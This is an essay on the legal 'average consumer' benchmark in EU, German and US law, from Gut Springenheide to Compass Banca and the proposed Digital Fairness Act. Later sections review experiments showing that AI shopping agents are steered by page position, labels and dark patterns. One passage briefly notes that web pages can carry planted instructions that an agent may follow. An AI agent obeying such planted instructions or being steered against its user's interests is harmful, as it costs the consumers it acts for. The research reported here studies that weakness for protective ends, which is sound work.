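German courts long judged advertising by how a "fleeting" consumer (*flüchtiger Verbraucher*), who only glances at a message, would understand it. They often banned an advertisement if a survey showed that about 10 to 15% of its audience misread it. Competitors and trade associations brought most of these cases, so a firm could use the misunderstandings of the least attentive customers to block a rival's advertising. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, an article written from a German perspective, argues that real German shoppers do not resemble the helpless, immature consumer the courts had portrayed.

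The Court of Justice approached the idea of the average consumer through trade law. A German ban on a wrapper that was lawful in France, for example, forced the manufacturer to repackage its goods or stay out of Germany. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the Court's approach to the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, about a French liqueur that was too weak to be sold under German rules. The Court preferred informing consumers to prohibiting products, and many prohibitions are unnecessary if shoppers read labels. Critics have complained ever since that this shifted attention from weak consumers to ordinary attentive ones.

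The benchmark's standard wording comes from a dispute over egg labelling. The German firm Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs marked "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". The six cereals made up 60% of the hens' feed, and each pack contained a slip promoting the feed's effect on the eggs. The local food office told the firm to remove both the description and the slip, and later fined its director. A German appeal court agreed with the office, reasoning that a significant proportion of consumers would wrongly conclude that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities.

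The next court up, the Federal Administrative Court, asked the Court of Justice whether the expectations that mattered were those of real consumers, which a survey could establish, or those of an ideal buyer whom judges define. If real consumers counted, it also asked whether the test should use the "informed average consumer" or the "casual consumer", and what percentage had to be misled.

In *Gut Springenheide*, the Court of Justice (1998) told national courts to judge such a label by what the average consumer would presumably expect from it, and described that consumer in the words that EU law still uses. Judges can usually do this without a survey. If a court finds the question particularly difficult, it may order a survey or an expert report under its national law, and it decides what percentage of consumers must be misled for the label to count as misleading. So the average consumer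 is mainly a legal construct, but judges may check it against real people. The Court of Justice left the German courts to decide whether the egg label was misleading.

Germany's highest civil court adopted the new consumer standard in 1999, in a case about a carpet advertisement, and added that people's attention depends on the situation. The preamble to the 2005 UCPD includes the standard and cautions that the test is not statistical. The operative articles use the phrase "average consumer" without defining it.

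Under the UCPD, if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, a court considers the average member of that group. A court also considers the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, even if the trader was addressing everybody. The group must be clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable to the practice because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. Credulous buyers therefore still have some protection if they form a group the trader could have identified. Section 247 of Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* contains a similar rule.

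### One label, several buyers

Suppose a survey finds that 12% of shoppers think the hens that laid "six-grain" eggs ate only those grains. Under the approach of Charles of the Ritz, the label is deceptive because some people believe something false. German courts would probably have agreed in the past, because 12% was within the range they usually found sufficient.

Whether the label would mislead the average consumer is a close question. People who buy six-grain bread know that it also contains water, salt and yeast, and they might read an egg box the same way, taking "six-grain" to mean that the feed contained six grains, which was true. But 40% of the feed was something else, and a shopper could fairly have expected the name to describe nearly all of it. If the cereals had made up only 5% of the feed, few judges would accept the comparison with bread.

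But if the claim on the slip of paper inside the pack was false and the feed did not improve the eggs, a careful shopper would have had no better way of knowing than a careless one. Judging claims by the average consumer instead of the credulous one therefore changes the result mainly where buyers could correct the mistake by reading on or using common knowledge. It matters much less for claims that only the seller can check, which include most claims about health, safety and durability.

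If the firm advertises the same eggs through a search engine to people who have been looking for ways to lower their cholesterol, the average member of that audience has a reason to hope, and may see a promise about health where other shoppers see a description of hen feed. Under both the UCPD and the FTC's 1983 statement, a court would judge the advertisement by how this audience would understand it, and the firm could well lose. British guidance takes a similar approach. Driscoll and Roake (2025), in *The DMCC Act and consumer protection*, report the CMA's example of consumers who care strongly about the environment and so may more readily believe misleading environmental claims. The group rule can also help sellers, for example when they advertise the same feed in a poultry farmers' magazine, because its readers know what hens eat.

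The percentages suggest that the American and German traditions were closer in practice than in wording. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against Firestone's "Safe Tire" advertisements, which a survey had found about 15% of people took to mean that every tire was free of defects. The 12% who misread the egg box might also count as a significant minority under the 1983 statement, but only if a judge thought their reading reasonable.

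Group rules are easiest to apply to named groups, such as children or doctors, but an online advertising system may pick out a few thousand people because they clicked on similar things. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis says that sellers can now divide consumers so finely that they deceive many small groups in slightly different ways. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant, adds that people used to see the same television and radio advertisements, whereas now it is unclear whom a court should compare a misled consumer with. She expects courts to rely more on surveys, which would bring the law closer to the statistical test that the UCPD's preamble rejects.

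### The internet user

When people began to shop through search engines, courts adjusted the benchmark to what a user of the new medium could be expected to know. The leading European case, *Google France* (2010), concerned trade mark law, which is a separate field but also uses the average consumer as a benchmark. People who searched for "Louis Vuitton" on Google's French site saw advertisements for imitation bags because the sellers had bought the name as a keyword. The Court of Justice held that the owner of a mark can stop the advertiser if a "normally informed and reasonably attentive internet user" cannot tell from the advertisement, or can tell only with difficulty, whether the goods come from the owner, a connected firm or somebody else.

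The Court did not expect this user to investigate. An advertisement that is too vague about its origin counts against the advertiser, even if one more click would have made the origin clear. The Court also considered that the advertisement appears just after the user has typed the brand's name, when it is natural to assume a connection. Courts have since used much the same hypothetical user in disputes over the liability of online marketplaces.

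American judges became less protective of online shoppers over time. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states compared a website that hid a rival's trade mark in its code to a misleading highway sign, which leads drivers to the wrong exit, where they may settle for the rival's shop even after they notice the mistake. In 2010 the same court reversed an order barring two independent car brokers from using web addresses such as buy-a-lexus.com. It held that reasonable and experienced online shoppers expect to explore by trial and error, and that inexperienced and imprudent ones are not relevant. A year later it lifted an order against a software company that had bought a competitor's product name as a search keyword. It said that shoppers were growing more careful as the internet lost its novelty, and that the labelling of the advertisements and the layout of the page mattered.

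The reasonable user standard still left judges room to disagree. When customers searched Amazon for MTM watches, which it did not sell, it displayed clearly labelled watches by other makers. In July 2015 a panel of the court ruled that a jury should decide whether this was confusing. In October, after one of the three judges changed his mind, the same panel ruled for Amazon by two votes to one on the same evidence.

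Records of consumers' behavior later made the question less speculative. In 2024 the court considered a law firm that had advertised on searches for a rival firm's name. The advertisements appeared about 109,000 times and 236 callers mentioned the rival, a rate of roughly 0.2%. The court found this far too low to show likely confusion.

The law adapted quickly, without new legislation. But the judges who decided in 2010 and 2011 that shoppers had become more skilled seem to have relied mostly on their own sense of how people browse. People can be familiar with a medium without understanding who pays for what they see there.

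### What Compass Banca changed

Behavioural economists object that even attentive buyers make predictable mistakes. How a choice is framed, which option is preselected and which price comes first all affect decisions, and extra information often doesn't help. An online seller can test many versions of a page and keep the one that sells most without making a false statement. Critics therefore regard the average consumer as a fiction that leaves real consumers poorly protected.

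An Italian court put this objection to the Court of Justice in the case of Compass Banca, a bank that offered customers an insurance policy along with a personal loan. The policy covered risks unrelated to the loan, and customers were free to refuse it. But they received both contracts to sign at the same time, and Italy's competition authority found that customers widely believed the two were a single package. It blamed the way the bank had framed the offer, and noted that people who apply for loans often need money quickly. The authority wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this disproportionate and offered other commitments. The authority rejected them and fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019.

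The Italian court asked whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, and whether the concept should now account for bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, attention and reasoning. In November 2024 the Court of Justice answered, without using either term, that the existing benchmark already allows for such limits because the consumer is only "reasonably" well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had pointed out that people who always acted rationally would not need protection from practices that distort their behaviour.

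The Court could cite earlier judgments in which the average consumer was far from perfect. Those judgments accepted that consumers pay less attention to some kinds of goods than to others, and that a trader can supply all the required information and still mislead by emphasizing part of it. In *Teekanne* (2015), a box of fruit tea showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained neither. The list of ingredients was correct, but the Court held that this might not be enough to undo the impression the pictures gave.

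In Compass Banca, the Court went further and accepted that cognitive biases in general can affect the average consumer. But the risk of such a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established", in the particular circumstances, that the practice affects a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour. A practice that would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer is still not banned, which Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, found reassuring. The Court also refused to treat selling a loan and an insurance policy together as unfair in all circumstances.

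Meeting these conditions takes evidence. Suppose an authority tests two versions of the bank's offer. When customers sign both contracts at once, 60% take the policy, compared with 20% when a week separates the two signings. The gap alone would not prove distortion, since some customers may like to finish the paperwork in one visit. The case would be much stronger if most buyers said afterwards that they had thought the policy was a condition of the loan. An authority that can run such a test can use the judgment, but few can test every suspicious screen. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the threshold rather high and expect national courts to disagree about when a bias has been duly established.

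### Whether to rewrite the definition

While preparing the DFA, the Commission consulted on whether to amend the definition of the average consumer, and respondents disagreed. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a list of demands from the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, calls for a definition that reflects "all consumers' potential vulnerability online". The ACM, the Dutch consumer regulator, welcomed the *Compass Banca* judgment but found it insufficient. According to Conventus Law, the ACM proposed that the law state that consumers have limited time and mental capacity and often rely on shortcuts.

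*Digital fairness*, a paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues for keeping the definition. It argues that courts have interpreted the concept consistently for over two decades, that reopening it would create legal uncertainty for 23 million companies, and that the real problem is uneven enforcement. It cites Compass Banca as proof that the present test is flexible enough. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) warned that rules built on broad notions of vulnerability could conflict with the principle that companies should collect as little personal data as possible. A shop that must treat vulnerable customers differently may first have to collect data to identify them.

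Industry's use of Compass Banca is a little awkward, because if the present definition already takes full account of human limits, writing those limits into it should do little harm. The real disagreement is over who has to prove what. Under the judgment, an enforcer must show in each case that a bias distorted the choice of a reasonably attentive person. Under the Dutch wording, limited attention would be the starting point, and the trader would have to explain why its page did not exploit it. That would make cases easier to win, but it would also expose honest traders to more of them, because every shop arranges its goods to appeal to people who are short of time.

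The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) largely keeps the substance of the UCPD, including its general ban on unfair practices, and aims to maintain the existing level of protection. The change is in Article 5(3), the rule on vulnerable groups. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal replaces the old list of infirmity, age and credulity with disability, age, credulity or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The drafters took the new phrase from the UCPD's rules on aggressive selling, where it refers to a misfortune or circumstance that a trader knowingly exploits.

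*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category, and describes it as consolidating readings of the UCPD that had already emerged. A recently widowed person choosing a funeral plan would have a good claim to protection under the new wording, and so might some of the borrowers in Compass Banca, if they needed money desperately enough.

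But this falls well short of what BEUC wanted. Being tired, distracted or in a hurry does not count as a grave misfortune, so a person who buys the wrong subscription on a phone at midnight would remain an average consumer. An enforcer relying on a bias would still need the evidence that Compass Banca requires. The proposal avoids some of that difficulty by banning certain manipulative designs outright. When the Commission published the text, the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it.

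## Does the average-consumer test fit a software buyer?

AI agents could soon shop for consumers without getting tired, but they may misread a page in ways no person would. A court that applies the average-consumer test imagines a person reading the page. If an agent read it instead, the court has to decide whether to judge the page by the agent's reading or the consumer's, even though the consumer only gave an instruction and never saw the page.

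### Busch's case for a machine benchmark

Christoph Busch, who suggested the withdrawal API, argues that consumer law has to change when software does the buying. His argument starts from the law's assumption that a human decides what to buy, which lawyers rarely state because it seems so obvious. Information duties, order buttons and withdrawal rights all apply just before or after the contract is made, when the law expects the buyer to be paying attention. A person who uses an agent decides earlier, when choosing the agent and setting its limits, and may not be at the screen when the contract forms.

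Busch next assumes that agents can read more than people. Critics of EU disclosure rules have long complained that consumers ignore the lists of standard information that traders must give them. An agent can read the whole list and pick out what matters to its user. Busch would rather legislators require more disclosure than less. They could require less because software can look up reviews and product tests for itself, but then a consumer's protection would depend on how good their agent is. Busch sees a start in the digital product passport, a structured file on a product's materials and repair that the EU will phase in between 2026 and 2030.

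The third premise is that agents make different mistakes than people do. Busch expects that an agent won't forget to cancel a trial subscription and probably won't be swayed by the size or color of a button. But someone could alter a product photograph so that software misreads it while people see no difference, or plant instructions in a web page that an agent may follow. An agent's behavior also varies with its instructions, so a court can't describe it as having a fixed character.

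Busch therefore asks whether courts need an "average Custobot test" (from "customer" and "robot"), but leaves the question open because researchers still know too little about how agents behave. Busch does want the EU to adopt a new ban, possibly in the DFA, similar to one proposed by the European Law Institute, which drafts model rules. The proposal would forbid businesses from designing an online interface in a way likely to "materially distort or impair" a digital assistant's ability to perform its functions.

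### The person behind the agent

One objection is that consumer law protects a person, whatever tool that person uses. A person who reads a foreign label through a translation app is still the consumer, and nobody has proposed judging the label by its effect on an average translation app. When an agent buys the wrong printer, its owner pays for it. On this view, a court should apply the usual test to the shop's practice and treat the agent as part of how the practice reached the consumer. The CMA's statement that UK law applies whether people or AI make the decisions fits this view.

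The objection is right about whom the law protects, but the average consumer is also a standard of attention, and the objection does not settle how attentive the page's reader must be. A translation app passes the words to a person to judge, whereas a buyer's agent judges them itself. If a shop's page fooled most agents but hardly any people, a court applying the human standard would find that it did not mislead the average consumer, even though thousands of consumers had ended up with the wrong printer.

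If agents and people made the same mistakes, courts could keep the human standard and lose little. Researchers have tested this since 2025.

### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a simulated online shop called ACES to study which products AI agents pick. They copied eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, and displayed each set in two rows of four. They told the agents to choose something that would suit a typical person. For each category they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, changing prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels to random products. This randomization let them measure the effects of position and labels separately. The main test compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

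All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favored the far-left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right side. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. Strong position effects also remained when a plain ranked list of product data replaced the web page.

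The next table shows how often a model would choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Model | "Sponsored" label | Rating 0.1 higher | "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 15.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 16.0% | 42.6% |

The agents slightly penalized advertised products and strongly favored those the platform endorsed. A 1% price rise reduced a product's sales by roughly 1.6 to 2.2%, close to published estimates for human shoppers. But with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing market share.

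The agents also made plain errors. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that one 28.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing in about 9% of trials. Newer models generally did better on these tests.

Two of the results are a problem for any legal benchmark. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a court's findings about the preview would have been wrong for the release. The researchers also had an AI system rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. In a quarter of the combinations of model and category, the new text significantly raised the product's market share, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. A person comparing the two descriptions might find neither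 misleading.

ACES had no human shoppers, and its agents saw one page and received a vague request. A specific request, such as one for the cheapest stapler with a metal body, leaves the software less discretion. In the experiment, telling the agents to prioritize price reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained.

In a later experiment, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such influences in money. They showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the premiums they could support ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Courts have to decide whether a practice matters enough to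 change a purchase, and a premium is a better guide to that than a finding that the cue "works". A premium doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, though, since popularity can be a fair reason to pay a little more.

### People and agents on the same pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people choosing between pairs of products in a test shop. Changing the order, rating or price, or adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!", moved people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points and agents' choices sometimes by 90 points or more. Part of this gap isn't a flaw, since most users would be happy with software that reliably picks the better-rated of two similar products. But an agent that responds so strongly to ratings will respond just as strongly to fake ones.

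Other experiments use dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into things they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance. Two studies from 2025 have conflicting results on whether agents cope with them worse than people do.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 web tasks that each contained one deceptive design, and collected another 100 from real websites. On the 600 built tasks, the six agents fell for the design between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. False signs of popularity fooled people in 18% of cases and most of the agents in around 90%. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted deceptive designs into the pages of 55 live consumer websites. Their 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the designs, and five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically detectable difference overall.

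People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, so the disagreement comes from the agents' results. One likely reason is that Cuvin and colleagues tested each generated task on an agent and then made the design more difficult based on the result, which would tend to produce designs that work well on software. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also fell for 55% to 71% of the designs from real websites, compared with 33% for people. SusBench's human volunteers were mostly young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers, so they may have been better at avoiding these designs than the average consumer.

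Even when people and software fail about equally often, they seem to fail for different reasons. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people skimmed and clicked through out of habit, while agents pressed on with the assigned task. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of the human participants noticed and removed it. Agents in similar situations sometimes recorded the problem but did nothing, because removing the item was not part of the task. In most of the tests, people supervising an agent avoided manipulative designs more often than people working alone. For pre-ticked boxes, the rates were 80% and 33%. But the supervisors were less likely to report noticing anything manipulative, because they watched the agent's choice and ignored the rest of the page.

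*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the latest of these studies, tests ordinary commercial steering without false statements. The researchers built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests that exactly one product satisfied best. Agents bought that product 78.6% of the time on neutral pages, but 17.3% of the time on pages with sponsored placements, late-appearing costs, pre-selected extras and similar features. In one follow-up test, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top raised its purchases from none to 48 out of 60. In ACES, the word "Sponsored" made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but this test shows how much the slot itself can increase purchases.

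The evidence is mixed on whether better models are better at resisting steering. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. Li and colleagues found roughly the opposite with newer models. In one of their simulated marketplaces, with steering switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7% of the time with brief reasoning and 90% with long reasoning. But when the same shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 attempts, never looking past the first page. Few people would have read 88 pages either, but Li and colleagues did not test human shoppers for comparison.

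These results support Busch's premise that agents make different mistakes from people, although agents don't make more mistakes in every study. They give less support to Busch's guess that agents would resist designs aimed at human weaknesses, since pre-ticked boxes and claims of popularity work on agents too.

### Reading the small print

If agents can use longer disclosures, Busch's preference for more of them makes sense. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested something close to this in a simulated car-rental market with a language model as the customer. The twenty-clause contract charged for a pre-selected extra unless the customer cancelled online before a deadline stated deep in the text. The model opened at least one seller's terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a software licence.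 Yet it cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals.

The model was playing a busy person with errands to run, so the 36% figure doesn't measure how well shopping agents perform. But it does show that software, like people, can read a disclosure and fail to act on it. The researchers also gave the customer an assistant, which was the same model with a specific job. Customers then met the deadline 97% of the time if the assistant could cancel the extra itself, and 93% if it could only give advice. When the rental company accepted cancellations only by telephone, the rate with an assistant fell to 13% at best. More disclosure therefore seems likely to help agents that have clear authority to act on it, as long as the shop can't block the action.

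### A million buyers and three models

When people shop for themselves, many of their individual mistakes cancel out, but shoppers who use the same model share its biases. Suppose a million people each want a fitness watch, and a shop shows eight equally good ones in two rows of four, as in ACES. If position made no difference, each watch would sell 125,000 units. The average effects that Allouah and colleagues measured imply that the second watch in the top row would sell about 270,000 if everyone used Claude Sonnet 4. It would sell about 158,000 if shoppers were split equally among the three models, because the other two mostly favor other columns.

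But using several models does not remove a bias they all share. If position made no difference, the whole top row would sell 500,000 watches. It would sell about 773,000 if everyone used Claude Sonnet 4, and about 699,000 with an even mix of models.

There is evidence that models make the same errors on tasks other than shopping. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Asking a second model to check a purchase may therefore help less than one would hope. However, these were exam-style questions, and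 the ACES models disagreed considerably about which watch to buy.

Shared habits can do harm even when the software is good. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of a simulated freight market, summarizes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that overall welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it outperforms every alternative available to each of them, because they all make its mistakes together. The simulation gives some reason for optimism. Its agents agreed to an extreme degree at first, but whether that lasted depended on how the market was organized, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. In a shop, too, a watch that every agent wants will sell out or become more expensive. But if the listing was deceptive, that does little for buyers whose purchases have already gone through.

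A court that looked for the average software buyer could miss a serious problem. Suppose a page misleads one model every time and no other model, and 12% of shoppers use that model. The average agent is not misled, yet 12% of purchases go wrong in the same way. In the United States, that 12% might count as a significant minority. In the EU, a shop that wrote its page with that model in mind has arguably directed a practice at that model's users, so the group rule could protect them. The group rule is much harder to apply to a shop that did not know which software was visiting.

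Courts could also define a reasonably careful agent instead of measuring a typical one, just as the average consumer is mainly a legal construct. Such an agent might follow the procedure Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, which fixed the user's request in writing before the search began and offered a tool for checking the evidence before buying. In the shop with 88 pages of results, the model's success rate rose from zero to 80%. This standard would not have to change with every model update. But people whose agents fell below it would lose their protection against the shop, like careless buyers under the present test, even though they had no chance to be careful themselves. They would have to turn to the company that supplied the agent, and whether it owes them loyalty is a separate question.

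Whichever benchmark courts choose, enforcers would find it easier to gather evidence about software than about people. The proof required under *Compass Banca* may take a costly experiment with human subjects. With software, an authority can run the main agents on a shop's page a thousand times with a suspicious label and a thousand times without it, then compare what they buy. Shops can run the same experiment to find the wording that sways agents most, and a shop that did so would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect.

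## Deceptive practice, from printed catalogues to manipulative interfaces

A shop can keep adjusting its web page until more buyers choose the expensive kettle, without ever making a false claim. Whether this breaks the law depends on what an enforcer can prove, and fraud, deception and unfairness each require different proof.

### What an enforcer has to prove

In US law, a seller's representation, omission or other practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. An omission counts when silence makes the rest of the message misleading, as when a dealer sells a rebuilt engine in factory packaging without mentioning its age. The materiality requirement excludes trivial errors. A bakery that dates its founding two years too early has misled its customers, but few of them would change what they buy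 if they knew.

To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show that anyone believed the claim or lost money, or that the seller meant to mislead. Fraud does require intent. Suppose a web shop displays "only 2 left" beside a kettle when it has 400 in the warehouse. If the owner typed the number to hurry people along, that is fraud as well as deception, and a customer who bought because of it could sue for any loss. If a faulty stock counter produced the number, there is no fraud because nobody meant to mislead, but the message is still deceptive because shoppers see the same words.

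A practice can be unfair without a misleading message. If a shop keeps its customers' card details and bills them a month later for a second kettle they did not order, the charge itself harms them. An enforcer has to prove that the injury is substantial, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that no benefit outweighs it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

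The UCPD uses slightly different categories. It bans misleading actions (including presenting accurate information in a misleading way), misleading omissions, and aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. An annex, which originally had 31 entries, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. As in US deception law, a violation does not require intent.

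### Fraud by post

Mail order made it easy to cheat people at a distance. A farmer in Iowa could hardly sue a swindler in New York, and an Iowa sheriff had no power there. But the federal government ran the mail, and in 1872, the year of Montgomery Ward's first catalogue, Congress made it a crime to use the mail for a scheme to defraud. John Farnsworth, the congressman behind the bill, blamed "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" in the big cities for fleecing country people.

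Under the federal mail fraud statute, prosecutors did not have to show that a scheme had worked. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that the statute also covered false promises, in a case about bonds whose seller never intended to pay what he had promised. This mattered for mail order because buyers paid on the strength of a promise. The Post Office could also cut off a suspected swindler's mail, but the Court limited that power in 1902. The case concerned a Missouri school that offered healing through the influence of the mind, and the Court considered the value of such treatment a matter of opinion.

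Because prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud, the statute worked well against a seller who cashed checks and shipped nothing. It worked poorly against a large catalogue house that filled its orders but exaggerated in its advertisements.

### From injured rivals to injured buyers

The catalogue house Sears, Roebuck sold sugar at a loss, on condition that customers also ordered other groceries, which made the whole order profitable. But it advertised the low price as the result of its great buying power, and suggested that grocers who charged more were treating their customers dishonestly. It also made false claims about how it bought its tea and coffee.

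The FTC ordered Sears to stop, and in *Sears, Roebuck & Co. v. FTC* (1919) a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld most of the order. The Commission did not have to prove that any rival had lost trade or that any buyer had believed the advertisements. It could stop practices that tended to injure competitors "directly or through deception of purchasers", even if no earlier court had condemned them. But the court struck out the part of the order that barred Sears from selling sugar below cost, so Sears could still do so if it stopped lying about the reason for the price.

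After the decision, the FTC no longer had to prove intent, but it still protected buyers only as a way of protecting honest competitors. In 1922 it won a Supreme Court case about underwear labelled "Natural Merino", some of which was only a tenth wool, because the maker was taking sales from firms that labelled their goods truthfully.

The Raladam company advertised its obesity remedy Marmola, which was made with dried animal thyroid, as safe to take without a doctor's advice. The FTC found that it could harm people, but lost the case in the Supreme Court in 1931 because it had not shown that a competitor was injured. By the Court's reasoning, the FTC was weakest where a seller had no competitors, which is also where buyers had the fewest alternatives.

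Congress closed this gap with the Wheeler-Lea Act in 1938. A House committee explained that the consumer would now be "of equal concern, before the law, with the merchant or manufacturer". Part of the FTC's problem had been a lack of evidence, though. It had meanwhile started a new case against Raladam with proof that competitors existed, and in 1942 it won in the Supreme Court under the old wording of the FTC Act.

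### Packages and demonstrations

Once packages had replaced the shop clerk, a false label was an ordinary deception case. But a package could also confuse shoppers without a false word on it. The box might be half empty, its "jumbo" size might be smaller than a rival's "large", or a weight such as 13¼ ounces might make prices hard to compare. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Monroe Friedman asked 33 young married women to find the cheapest package by weight for each of 20 supermarket products. They chose wrongly about 43% of the time.

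Senator Philip Hart of Michigan began hearings on packaging in 1961, and Congress passed the Fair Packaging and Labeling Act in 1966. It requires a label to identify the product and the firm responsible for it, and to state the net quantity in a set place on the main panel. It also lets regulators make rules about "cents off" claims and needlessly empty space in packages. Unlike Section 5, which the government enforced by bringing a case after a misleading label appeared, the Act fixed the format in advance for everyone.

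Hart had also wanted a power to set standard package sizes, but Congress replaced it with voluntary standards. Shoppers could now find the weight but still had to work out the price per ounce themselves. Massachusetts and other states later required unit prices on the shelf, and a 1998 EU directive did the same. Unit pricing seems a better answer to Friedman's result than printing the weight in larger type.

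Television brought back the salesman's demonstration, but viewers could not touch the product. A 1959 Colgate-Palmolive commercial appeared to show Rapid Shave cream softening sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it clean at once. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass, and real sandpaper of that kind needed about 80 minutes of soaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding of deception because the company had told viewers they were seeing proof when they were not. The Court did not object to advertisers using mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under hot studio lights, as long as they did not present the potatoes' texture as proof of the ice cream's.

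### Interfaces that steer

A website's owner controls the label, the demonstration and the steps to payment. Some dark patterns are deceptive, such as a countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads. Others contain nothing false. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes several of these, including click fatigue (putting too many steps between consumers and the choice they want) and nagging (repeatedly asking for the same decision).

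The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of such designs by offering Americans a paid data-protection plan. When the screen simply let them accept or decline, 11% accepted. When the prominent button accepted the plan and refusing took extra steps, 26% accepted, and adding more obstacles to refusing raised the figure to 42%. This is strong evidence that such designs affect purchases, but an enforcer alleging deception would still have to identify something misleading. Friction is easier to challenge as unfairness, or under a statute that prescribes how a particular kind of sale must work.

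Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act in 2010, after a Senate inquiry found that companies were enrolling people in paid membership clubs just after they checked out at familiar online shops, which passed on their card details. The act banned shops from passing on card details in this way. It also requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms before taking payment details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel.

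The FTC used this Act in its largest case about interface design. In 2023 it sued Amazon over Prime, the company's subscription for free shipping and video. According to the complaint, shoppers had to look for an inconspicuous link to buy something without joining, and cancelling took four pages and six clicks through a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The FTC alleged that Amazon had breached the 2010 Act and that charging people without their consent was an unfair practice.

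In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 by collecting payment details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Days later, with the trial under way, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. The penalty depended on the 2010 Act, since the FTC generally cannot obtain one for a first breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Because the case settled, it produced no appeal judgment for other courts to follow. In the EU, Amazon had agreed with the European Commission and national authorities in 2022 to let customers leave Prime in two clicks, but customers there received no comparable refund.

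### The proposed EU ban

The European Commission puts manipulative design first among the problems that the DFA is meant to solve. Under Article 10, a trader could not run a website or app in a way that would probably deceive or manipulate its users, or materially distort their buying decisions by some other means. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online hosts and platforms. But Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, while Article 25 applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or data protection law already covers.

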